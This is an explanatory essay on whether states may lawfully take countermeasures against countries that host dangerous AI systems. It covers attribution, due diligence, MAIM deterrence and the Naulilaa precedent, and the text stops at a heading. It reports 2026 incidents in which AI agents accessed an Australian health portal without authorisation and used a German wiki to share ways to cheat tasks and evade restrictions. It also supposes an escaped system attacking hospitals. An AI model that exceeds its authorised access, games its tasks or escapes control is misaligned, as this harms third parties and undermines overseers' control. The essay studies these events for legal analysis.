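# Countermeasures and collective countermeasures against states hosting dangerous AI systems

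## What is a countermeasure, and why would one be aimed at an AI system abroad?

A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily break international law, but that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier breach by the target state and aims to restore compliance. One government might freeze another's assets, withhold a payment, suspend trade rights guaranteed by a treaty, or disable computers on the other's territory, any of which could violate the other state's rights. The law excuses countermeasures because there is no world police force, so outside the UN Security Council each state has to enforce its own rights.

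An AI system running on machines in one state, the host state, can do damage in another through a network. Officials of the affected state cannot enter the foreign data centre and switch the system off. If the host state does nothing, the affected state must decide whether it may lawfully act on those machines remotely, or put pressure on the host through trade, finance or diplomacy.

A similar case has already arisen with ordinary malware. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, starts from the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica between April and June 2022, when two Russia-based criminal groups paralysed the tax and customs systems, kept health workers out of patients' records and demanded $25 million. She concludes that if a state carried out the attacks, or failed in a legal duty to stop them, Costa Rica could have responded with countermeasures,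 including an operation to disable the servers behind the attacks. Whether a countermeasure aimed at an AI system abroad is lawful will also depend mostly on whether one of these two conditions is met.

### Obligation, breach and attribution

The standard text on the subject is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or the ILC Articles. The Commission is a UN body of 34 experts who codify and develop international law. The Articles set out secondary rules, which determine when a state answers for breaking a duty and what other states may then do about it. The duties themselves, which lawyers call primary rules, come from treaties and custom. The ILC Articles cannot settle whether a government must rein in a runaway AI system on its soil, because that depends on primary rules.

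Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A state can act only through people, so the law needs rules of attribution to decide whose conduct counts as the state's own. The obligation may come from a treaty, custom or some other source, but it must bind that state at the time of the conduct.

A state can break international law by doing nothing. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held Albania responsible for damage to British ships from mines in Albanian waters. Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but Albania was at fault because it knew of them, or must have known, and warned nobody. The precedent counts against a government that does nothing while something dangerous on its territory harms foreigners.

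A state can breach many of its international obligations without causing damage or acting with bad intent. Because some obligations do require one or the other, the Commission laid down no general rule. A government also cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its own law allowed, or even compelled, what it did.

A state that commits a wrongful act (the "responsible state") acquires new duties. It must stop if the act is still going on, and it must make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or acknowledging the breach. Countermeasures are a way to enforce these duties.

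### Excuses for a breach

The International Law Commission's (ILC) Articles list six circumstances that excuse conduct which would otherwise be a breach: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure (an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible), distress (an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in his or her care) and necessity. Article 22 excuses a breach of an obligation towards another state "if and to the extent" that the act is a countermeasure against that same state and meets the conditions in a later chapter. The Commission describes all six excuses as a shield rather than a sword. The obligation remains in force, and the state must resume performance once the excuse lapses. A state that pleads an excuse must also prove it.

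In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of barrages on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work and pleaded necessity. Czechoslovakia then diverted the river, and the ICJ had to decide whether Hungary's earlier breach justified the diversion as a countermeasure. In 1997, the Court held that necessity, even if Hungary could establish it, would not have ended the treaty. It accepted that a countermeasure can justify otherwise unlawful conduct, but rejected this one as disproportionate.

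Five other kinds of response rest on different legal grounds:

- Self-defence answers an armed attack and may involve military force, which a countermeasure may not.
- Necessity requires no earlier wrong by the other state, but the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
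- Consent removes the wrong altogether, provided the host state freely agrees before or during the operation and the operation stays within the terms of that agreement.
- Security Council action rests on the Council's power under the UN Charter to decide on measures, force included, to maintain or restore international peace.
- Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as cutting off voluntary aid, and so needs no excuse.

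### From armed reprisals to countermeasures

States responded to unlawful acts with unlawful acts of their own long before the term "countermeasures" came into use, and Dias dates the practice to the 1800s. These responses were called reprisals and could be military. Arbitrators gradually limited them. In 1928, a tribunal ruling on Portugal's claim against Germany over damage in Portugal's southern African colonies looked for a prior breach, a prior demand and a proportionate response. Two years later, in the Cysne case between the same two countries, arbitrators held that states may take reprisals only against the provoking state, so an innocent country harmed by them keeps its claim.

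The UN Charter of 1945 prohibited states from using force outside narrow exceptions, and "reprisals" has since come to mean only certain acts in wartime. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "countermeasures" to 1978, when arbitrators in an aviation dispute between France and the United States were among the first to use it. The ICJ used it in 1980, in the case about the hostages at the US embassy in Tehran.

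The new name kept some of the old associations. James Crawford, who led the last stage of the Commission's work on state responsibility, called countermeasures deeply controversial because of their history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy. In the 1990s several developing countries objected that they were archaic and favoured strong states. This concern partly applies to AI, since few governments could remotely disable a foreign data centre, while many could find themselves hosting one.

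### Which rules bind every state

The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2001 and commended them to governments, leaving open whether it would adopt them later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025). Delegates to the Assembly's legal committee were still discussing that question in October and November 2025, when a working group examined the case for a convention, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The United Nations lists a further Assembly resolution on the Articles, 80/159, on 15 December. States have praised the Articles more readily than they have agreed to make them a treaty. For the United Kingdom, Reisman (2025), in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, ranked them among the Commission's most important achievements. For the United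 States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, credited them with giving "useful guidance", which does not amount to calling them binding.

In the meantime, states are bound by custom, which is general practice that they accept as law. There is little dispute about its core rules on countermeasures. Most governments that commented during the drafting accepted that an injured state may take countermeasures, and there is now general agreement that a countermeasure must respond to a prior breach and aim at compliance rather than punishment. Proportionality is about as widely accepted, since even the United States, the sharpest critic of the detailed rules, agreed that a countermeasure must be proportionate and necessary (in the sense of being needed, which is distinct from the legal excuse called necessity).

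The procedural conditions are less well established. The Articles require an injured state to demand compliance and offer to negotiate before it acts. Dias reports that the Czech Republic and Ireland noted the controversy within the Commission and suggested that some procedural conditions were new law rather than a record of existing law. Singapore thought that some of the conditions did not belong in the text. The United States considered everything beyond necessity and proportionality "far from clear". Courts and arbitrators have applied several of the conditions, including prior demand, but in few cases and without much detail. If accused of skipping a procedural step, the United States could therefore argue that the law did not clearly require it, but it could not use that argument against a charge of disproportion.

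States and scholars also disagree about the use of countermeasures in cyber operations. Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to or questioned it. Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union have published national positions (official statements of how international law applies to cyber operations) that don't mention countermeasures. Chen and colleagues, a joint group of Chinese and European lawyers, agree that the rules are customary law but disagree about what follows. The European members think the Commission's conditions apply online by default. The Chinese members think cyber countermeasures are permissible only if each restriction works as well online as it does elsewhere, and they do not think states have settled whether this is so.

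The same group reports that China strongly opposed the idea in 2017 but has since been mostly silent. The group suggests this is because Beijing may need the doctrine to justify parts of its own Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That is the lawyers' interpretation of China's interests, and no official statement confirms that China has changed its mind.

### Why touching a foreign server needs an excuse

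An operation against an AI system abroad needs a legal excuse only if it would otherwise breach an international obligation. Most obviously, it might breach the obligation to respect sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and what stands on it. Governments disagree about how far sovereignty is a binding rule for operations against computers. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, classifies their positions and applies them to AI infrastructure.

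France and the African Union, which has a common position for its 55 member states, hold that any unauthorised access by one state to systems on another's territory breaches sovereignty, whatever the effects. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, broadly following the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding 2017 restatement by independent experts. The United Kingdom does not accept that international law contains a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervention, which covers coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. The United States has avoided committing itself.

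Suppose a foreign agency enters a data centre's systems only to look around. France would already consider this a breach of international law. On the Tallinn Manual's view it probably is not, but shutting the machines down would be, because they would stop working. On the United Kingdom's view, even the shutdown might not need to be justified as a countermeasure, unless it coerced the host government or broke another rule, such as the ban on force or a treaty.

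Kurosaki mainly argues that a state that denies the rule, as Britain does, cannot easily invoke it when foreigners enter its own AI infrastructure. If they steal training data but leave everything running, the state may have no breach to point to and hence no basis for a countermeasure. He also thinks that custom is moving towards the French and African position. The number of states behind that position gives his view some support, but custom depends on consistent practice as well as declared views, and some of the loudest defenders of cyber sovereignty, including China and Russia, are regularly accused of intruding into foreign networks. The African Union has the broadest rule against intrusion but has not yet endorsed countermeasures.

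A cautious government would plan on needing a legal excuse whatever its own reading of the law, because the host state may well take the French view. Economic pressure can need an excuse too. For example, freezing a state's assets may breach several agreements at once.

### An invented example

A private company runs an AI system in a data centre in the host state. The data centre holds 20,000 AI chips, the specialised processors that run such systems, and serves 300 other customers. The system escapes its operator's control and breaks into hospital networks in another country, the injured state, causing $40 million of damage there. The host government learns of this on day 1, receives a demand on day 2 to stop the system, and has done nothing by day 5. The injured state has no cyber force of its own and asks a third state for help.

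A country with crippled hospitals is "injured" in the legal sense only if the host state breached an obligation towards it. Nobody in the host government ordered the intrusion, so a breach still has to be shown.

Three variants change one fact each:

- The unaware host: the government does not know that the system is causing harm.
- The struggling host: the government knows, and is trying to stop the system, but failing.
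- The early alarm: the system has escaped, and no harm has happened yet.

The conditions to test against these facts come mainly from the ILC Articles:

1. The host state must have committed an internationally wrongful act, and a state that misjudges this acts at its own risk.
2. The measure must aim to make the host state stop or repair its breach.
3. It must not involve force, and it must respect certain basic obligations, including those that protect fundamental human rights and diplomatic premises.
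4. It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
5. It must be proportionate, and its target must be the responsible state and no other.
6. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and must suspend the measure once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides.
7. The state that acts must be one with a right to do so, which is plain enough for the injured state and contested for its allies, with Estonia and France on opposite sides.
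8. No special rule, such as a treaty with its own enforcement procedure, may have displaced the general ones.

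## What must the host state have done wrong first?

General international law does not forbid a state from hosting, building or training a dangerous AI system. A government that wants to take countermeasures over one must point to a duty that the host state has already broken. The host may have run the system itself, directed or controlled the company that ran it, knowingly let the harm continue, neglected a duty to prevent it, or broken a treaty on AI.

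### When the state runs the system

Under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state. If an intelligence service operates a system that breaks into foreign hospitals, the government cannot avoid responsibility by showing that nobody ordered the intrusion. Under Article 7, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. The Commission wrote that rule for people, and an AI system is neither an organ nor a person in law. But officials chose to deploy it, and the simplest analysis is that its actions are part of their conduct.

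Article 5 also attributes to the state the conduct of private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A company that defends government networks under a statute might qualify, but only for that work. A defence contract does not make the company's commercial activities state conduct.

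### When a company runs the system

International law does not normally attribute a company's conduct to a state. Article 8 makes an exception for conduct the company carries out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ has read "control" narrowly. In 1986 it considered abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets, but the Court held that this was not enough to make the abuses American conduct. Nicaragua needed to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

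The Court confirmed the test in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It declined to adopt the looser "overall control" standard that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied to organised armed groups in 1999.

By this standard, a government can fund an AI laboratory, supply its chips, own its shares and set its research goals without being responsible for a particular intrusion by one of the laboratory's systems. The test is hardest to meet when a system has escaped, because the state can hardly control through the company a system that the company no longer controls. However, according to the Commission, a state that did have effective control of an operation remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignored particular instructions. A ministry that directs a company to attack one foreign network may therefore be responsible for the damage when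 the system spreads to a second, unless the spread went clearly beyond the task.

A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the event. The ICJ held that the militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 was not initially Iran's act, but became so once the country's leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages as a means of pressure. Article 11 attributes private conduct to a state only if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. A minister's praise alone for an AI system's intrusion would not meet this test, but a government would probably meet it by taking over the system and keeping it running against the same targets.

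### When the state knows and does nothing

An injured state will usually find it easier to rely on due diligence, because the breach is the host government's own failure to act. The injured state does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the host state. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the ICJ described a duty on every state "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against other states' rights. Lawyers generally look for knowledge, capacity and serious harm.

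Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. The Court accepted this as proof that Albania knew about the mines. It let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because a state that controls a territory also controls most of the evidence about what happens there. But it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, or infer knowledge merely from the mines being in Albanian waters.

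The evidence would be harder to find for a data centre, which looks much the same from outside whether its systems are translating documents or attacking hospitals. Governments do not normally watch the traffic of private servers. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 accepts that a state can breach the duty when it should have known of the harmful operation, but most of its experts did not think that states must monitor networks to find out.

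Due diligence requires more of states with more capacity. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ explained that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, but does not break its duty merely because the harm occurs anyway. A government with a large cyber agency and legal power over its data centres has to do more than one with neither.

The Tallinn Manual sets the threshold of harm at "serious adverse consequences" for the other state. Physical damage is not required. The paralysis of a hospital network would very likely meet the threshold, but a few hours of minor disruption to a public website would not.

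Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and Japan accept that it does. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish it. They can cite a 2015 report in which a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The British government reasons that states would not have described the norm as non-binding if they already regarded it as law.

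The other side answers that the Court stated a general duty about the use of territory in 1949, though the case happened to involve sea mines, and that a general rule does not need new state practice for each new technology. This argument seems stronger in principle. But a state that takes countermeasures against a host in the sceptical group can expect the host to deny that it broke any rule.

### Duties to prevent harm in advance

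Due diligence in the Corfu Channel sense usually concerns a particular harmful activity that the state knows about. Other duties apply earlier, to risks that a state ought to foresee. The ICJ set out the best established of these in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary international law requires every state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities within its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment. The Court rejected the view that this duty covers only direct harm to a neighbouring state, and held that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves, but courts and governments give them great weight.

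An injured state could build an argument about AI on this opinion. It would say that the host state licensed the data centre and had scientific warnings about uncontrolled systems, yet required no safeguards from the company. The Court's reasoning does not depend on attributing the company's conduct to the state. The Court also applied the general duty to greenhouse gases without asking for separate state practice on them, which helps the case for applying due diligence to computers without new practice.

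However, the duty protects the environment, and a crippled hospital network is not environmental damage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". A system that opened a dam or caused a chemical leak would fit the existing rule better than one that locked doctors out of patients' files.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue from human rights instead. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay where the harm may be irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. On their view, the duty applies if experts cannot rule extinction out, even without proof that it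 is likely.

This argument has several weaknesses as a basis for countermeasures. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is disputed. It is also unclear how far the right to life protects people in other countries. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that states must deal with activities on their territory, including those of companies, that foreseeably threaten lives abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a climate complaint by young people from Portugal against 32 other states. And if Druzin and colleagues are right that existing regulation does not address extinction at all, almost every government is in breach, including the one that wants to take countermeasures. That government would have to explain what it had done that the host state had not.

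A treaty could remove much of this uncertainty. The same article describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but notes that it does not specifically address existential risk. The Convention also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could breach it by tolerating AI that violates people's rights, but not simply by letting a company train a very capable model. If a future treaty banned such training, any party that had undertaken to prevent it would be in breach as soon as a training run started.

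### Why danger alone is not enough

The law of countermeasures does not allow a state to act before a breach has occurred, even if the breach is imminent. Some states claim that the law of self-defence is different and allows them to act against an imminent attack.

In its Danube judgment, the ICJ distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing one. Czechoslovakia began building the works for its diversion of the river in November 1991 and dammed the river in October 1992. The Court held that the construction was not yet a wrongful act, even though its purpose was obvious, and that Czechoslovakia committed the breach only when it diverted the water. Likewise, a host state that buys chips, builds a data centre and trains a model its neighbours fear is at most preparing for a breach.

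In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of their 2024 chapter, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen apply this thinking to the question of whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. They find it extremely unlikely that the development amounts to an armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so self-defence is not available. They also conclude that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention, which is the prior breach they consider, so countermeasures are mostly ruled out too.

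They think a carefully limited sabotage operation might stay below the threshold of force and avoid coercing China. International law has no rule against sabotage as such, just as it has none against espionage, so an operation that stayed within those limits would break no rule and need no excuse. Their summary tests the operation against the rules on force and intervention, but on the French and African Union view, entering Chinese systems without permission already breaches sovereignty. The law of countermeasures could not excuse that breach, because China has done nothing wrong first. On their analysis, the United States therefore has a lawful option only if it is right to be reluctant to treat sovereignty as a separate rule.

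*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each power holds back from an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it knows its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the major powers, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

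They offer this as strategy and do not claim that it fits the law of countermeasures, which it does not. They say a state should expect sabotage once any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. But a rival's belief about the future is not a breach by the state that runs the project. Nor would the sabotage aim to bring that state back into compliance, since there is no obligation for it to comply with. Even if the fear is well founded, the rival would have to rely on self-defence, necessity or a Security Council decision.

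A state also could not create the missing obligation by announcing a red line, because one state cannot bind another with a threat. Both would have to agree to the line. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and a clear separation between destabilising projects and ordinary AI services. If governments put those terms in a treaty, breaching them would be a wrongful act and countermeasures might follow.

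States would first need a limit that they could define and observe. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, finds that MAIM lacks one. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as one red line. MIRI replies that such research might move too fast for a rival to respond, and that developers can approach the line in steps too small to justify a reaction. It would place the limit earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of computing power into large data centres, which foreign governments could monitor more easily. MIRI is writing about deterrence, but the point also applies to law, since it is hard to hold a state in breach of a limit that cannot be clearly identified.

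The same essay describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on advanced AI. Its members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. Even without the ban on force, such a strike would fail the first condition for countermeasures. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed out could not violate the moratorium by training a model.

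### Whose conduct were the intrusions of 2026?

Several companies reported in 2026 that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered other organisations' computers. The clearest case for testing these rules is the intrusion into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to obtain restricted data from one Australian agency, then got into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. The company wrote to the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September.

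The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and took his government's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had gone where they were not authorised to go, and apologised.

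None of this gives Australia a basis for countermeasures against the United States. OpenAI is a private company and was testing its own product. To attribute the intrusion to the United States, Australia would need evidence that US officials had instructed the company or controlled this particular operation. Regulating the company or buying its services would not be enough. OpenAI's apology also does not mean that the US government has adopted the intrusion as its own conduct.

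The duty of due diligence does not help much in establishing a breach by the United States. The United States is the host state only if the agent ran on machines there, though a duty based on jurisdiction over the company might apply even if it ran elsewhere. More importantly, OpenAI appears to have identified the intrusion about two months after it happened, so it is hard to see how US officials could have known in June, when it could still have been stopped. If they learned of it in August, they might have been expected to warn Australia, but they could no longer have prevented the intrusion.

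The harm was also limited. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Australia's defence minister said that the portal held only aggregated data. Australia understandably still considered the intrusion serious, but that does not make its consequences serious enough for a breach of due diligence.

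The two governments also differ on the law. Australia has said a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful cyber act from its territory if it knows about the act and is able to end it. The United States has said it does not find enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence.

The German case is weaker still. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries a Reuters report, says researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The activity began in May, and the agents used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers connected the agents to OpenAI through user names, server logs and visits by the company's employees. This evidence links the activity to a company but does not implicate a government.

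DseWiki also invites the public to edit its pages. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that one security researcher called the activity a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputes this. Germany accepts that due diligence applies online, so it would face fewer doctrinal objections than Australia might. But defaced pages on a private hobbyists' site do not obviously affect any right of the German state.

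OpenAI says that its models in Australia took actions it did not intend. Intent makes no difference to attribution to the United States, because nothing links the state to those actions in the first place. It would matter more if a government had been running the agent. Tsvetelina van Benthem raises that possibility in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She notes that the incidents so far have involved companies and their victims, then imagines a state whose defensive AI model mounts an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. That case raises the question of whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent.

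The ICJ has not required intent to violate another state's rights for a breach of sovereignty over physical territory. In 2015 it held Nicaragua responsible for digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican land, even though Nicaragua claimed the land. If the same approach applies to computers, a state could violate sovereignty by accident. Intervention is different because it requires coercion, and it is difficult to coerce a government without meaning to. In the Lieber Institute summary, Corn and Jensen focus on the outcome the acting state intends. A host that fails in due diligence cannot rely on a lack of intent, because its fault is that it knew of the harm and did nothing to stop it.

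These incidents may matter more for the next case than in their own right. Until the summer of 2026, a government could plausibly say that it had no reason to expect such behaviour from a company's test systems. Several public admissions have made that claim less convincing. A government that knows of the general risk may still not know of a particular intrusion, but its claim of ignorance is easier to challenge. The admissions also strengthen the argument that a careful state would have required companies to report such events quickly.

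### The escaped system

In the invented example, the host government neither runs the escaped system nor directs the company behind it, and it has not adopted the attack on the hospitals as its own. No AI treaty applies. The injured state therefore has to rely on the host state's duty of due diligence.

The injured state has a good case. The host has known about the harm since day 1 and presumably has the power to order the operator to disconnect the machines or to have the data centre's electricity cut off. The law sets no fixed deadline, and the host could reasonably spend a few hours checking the report, but with hospitals out of action, doing nothing until day 5 is unreasonable. That inaction is the breach. If most of the $40 million of damage occurred before the government knew, the host does not owe compensation for that part merely because the data centre is on its soil.

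The injured state's own public position may weaken its claim. The United Kingdom, for example, would be relying on a duty that it has publicly said states have not yet established for cyberspace, and the host could cite that statement against it. This problem does not arise if both states accept the duty.

A host state that does not know about the attack has not breached its duty of due diligence, unless the injured state can show that the host must have known. Once the host receives a warning that identifies the data centre and gives some evidence of the attack, it has to act, though a vague message to a public inbox might not be enough to trigger this duty.

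A host state that is struggling to contain the system is in breach only if it has not used all reasonable means. Suppose its engineers have tried for four days to isolate the system, and the one remaining option is to shut down the whole data centre, which serves 300 other customers. If the government refuses because those customers would lose business, the injured state can argue that, with hospitals down, a shutdown is a reasonable step that the host has failed to take. The argument is weaker if the other customers include the host's own emergency services. If the host has tried all reasonable means and failed, it is not in breach, and the injured state would have to obtain its consent to an operation or plead necessity.

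The early alarm, where no harm has happened yet, is the hardest variant for anyone who thinks the law should prevent disasters. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The ICJ applied the same logic to genocide in 2007. It held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, but that the state is responsible for failing only if genocide then takes place. So a host that knows of the escape may already have a duty to act, but its neighbours cannot yet take countermeasures over its failure to do so.

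Some duties, however, require a particular step, and a state breaches them by omitting it, whether or not harm follows. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road near the Nicaraguan border, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. If a treaty obliged the host to report escaped AI systems immediately, the host would be in breach as soon as it failed to do so. A countermeasure could then press the host to report, but it could not be justified as though the failure to report were the feared attack.

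## What if the acting state is mistaken?

Suppose the injured state disables the data centre and later learns that the host government never knew about the attack on the hospitals. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 49, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, requires that the earlier breach actually happened. A state that acts on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if that assessment was wrong.

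The rule covers mistakes of law as well as mistakes of fact. A government could be right about everything that happened in the data centre and still lose its case, because a tribunal might decide that due diligence does not yet bind states in cyberspace.

### Should an honest mistake count?

The main legal support for a more lenient rule comes from the 1978 arbitration between France and the United States over air services. The arbitrators wrote that a state may respond to a situation which "in one State's view" violates an obligation, and that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". Read alone, these phrases suggest that the acting state's belief is enough. The Commission rejects that reading, pointing out that France had broken the agreement, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether an unjustified belief was enough.

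Under a more modest proposal, good faith would reduce the consequences of a mistake but would not make the measure lawful. Dias finds this suggestion in a 1992 report to the Commission, in the commentary on an earlier draft of the Articles, and among scholars.

The best argument for leniency is that no court will rule on the facts while the hospitals are still down. A government that investigates carefully and gets it wrong has behaved better than one that invents a pretext, and a rule that treats them alike may deter only the careful one. The law of self-defence seems to offer a parallel. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 accepts that a state may use force against an imminent armed attack if it has reasonable grounds to expect one, according to Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*. It would be odd to hold a state to a stricter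 standard for switching off a server than for launching an airstrike.

The best argument for the strict rule is that someone must bear the loss from a mistaken operation, and it should be the state that chose to act and could have checked further. If an honest belief excused the operation, the loss would fall on an innocent host. The strict rule also avoids having to test a belief that rests on secret intelligence. The parallel with self-defence also gives weaker support for excusing mistakes than it appears to. In 2003 the ICJ rejected the United States' claim that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms were self-defence. A mine had damaged a US warship, and the court held that "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence that Iran had laid the mine was insufficient.

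Most authorities favour the strict view. The Chinese and European lawyers in Chen and colleagues' paper disagree about much else, but both groups say that a good-faith belief in an earlier breach is insufficient. The Chinese group adds that relying on a state's confidence in its own judgement leaves too much room for abuse. The United States comes close to combining the two views. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that states need only act reasonably when they attribute a cyber operation, since nobody can demand absolute certainty. But he accepted that a state which takes countermeasures after a wrong attribution may be held responsible for them.

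The two parts of Egan's position are compatible. A government can use the reasonableness standard to judge when it is sensible to act, while the strict rule determines who is liable if the government was wrong.

### The interpreter at Naulilaa

The leading case on a mistaken reprisal began in October 1914, when Germany was at war and Portugal was still neutral. Dr Schultze-Jena, an official from German South West Africa (now Namibia), rode to the border of Portuguese Angola with about 20 men to seek permission to import food and, he hoped, to arrange a postal route to Germany. His interpreter, Jensen, barely understood Portuguese. The party camped on the Portuguese side, probably without realising it.

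The arbitrators' award of 1928, published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), reconstructs what followed. A Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, rode out and told the Germans to leave. After some discussion, Schultze-Jena agreed to go and see the captain in charge of the district. The captain was at Cuamato, about 50 kilometres from the fort at Naulilaa, but Jensen thought he was at Naulilaa.

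The party reached the fort on 19 October, but the captain was not there. Sereno produced the captain's written order to show that the Germans had to go on to Cuamato. Jensen mistook it for a letter that had just arrived. Schultze-Jena, understandably suspicious, refused to go and mounted his horse. Sereno seized the bridle. According to every eyewitness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena then aimed his carbine at Sereno while one of his officers drew a pistol. Sereno, who was unarmed, ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died.

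Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)* notes that the authorities of the two colonies did not contact each other about the shooting and that Germany did not demand satisfaction before it attacked. On 31 October, German troops destroyed the fort at Cuangar. They attacked four more posts in November. On 18 December, a larger expedition took Naulilaa after a violent fight, then went home the next day. The Portuguese army retreated north, and the local population revolted in the region the army had left.

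Germany defended the attacks as lawful reprisals and claimed that Sereno had lured its delegation into an ambush. The three Swiss arbitrators did not believe this, because Sereno had urged the Germans to bring their bedding, which made no sense if he was luring them to a fort barely an hour away. They blamed the interpreter's misunderstandings, Schultze-Jena's imprudence and a gesture that Sereno may have misread as a threat. Portugal had broken no rule of international law, so Germany had no right to take reprisals, even if its governor sincerely believed there had been an ambush.

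That was enough to defeat the German defence, but the arbitrators gave two further grounds that would have applied even if Portugal had been at fault. Germany had made no prior demand, and its six attacks were plainly out of proportion to the incident.

The same award deals with a clearer case of honest error. In August 1914 the commander of a German post in East Africa heard a rumour that Portugal had entered the war. His governor had asked the Portuguese for confirmation and ordered border posts to hold back meanwhile, but the post had no wireless and the telegram came too late. Fearing an attack, the commander struck first. His men attacked the Portuguese post of Maziua in Mozambique and killed the Portuguese commander and a woman. Germany accepted responsibility in principle, and the arbitrators held that it owed full compensation for the deaths, injuries and damaged property.

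Germany did not claim that the Maziua attack was a reprisal, so the case does not directly decide this question. Germany's sincerity did not reduce what it owed for the immediate damage, but its prompt apology was one reason the arbitrators refused to attribute a Portuguese company's later loss of revenue to the attack.

### What evidence does a state need?

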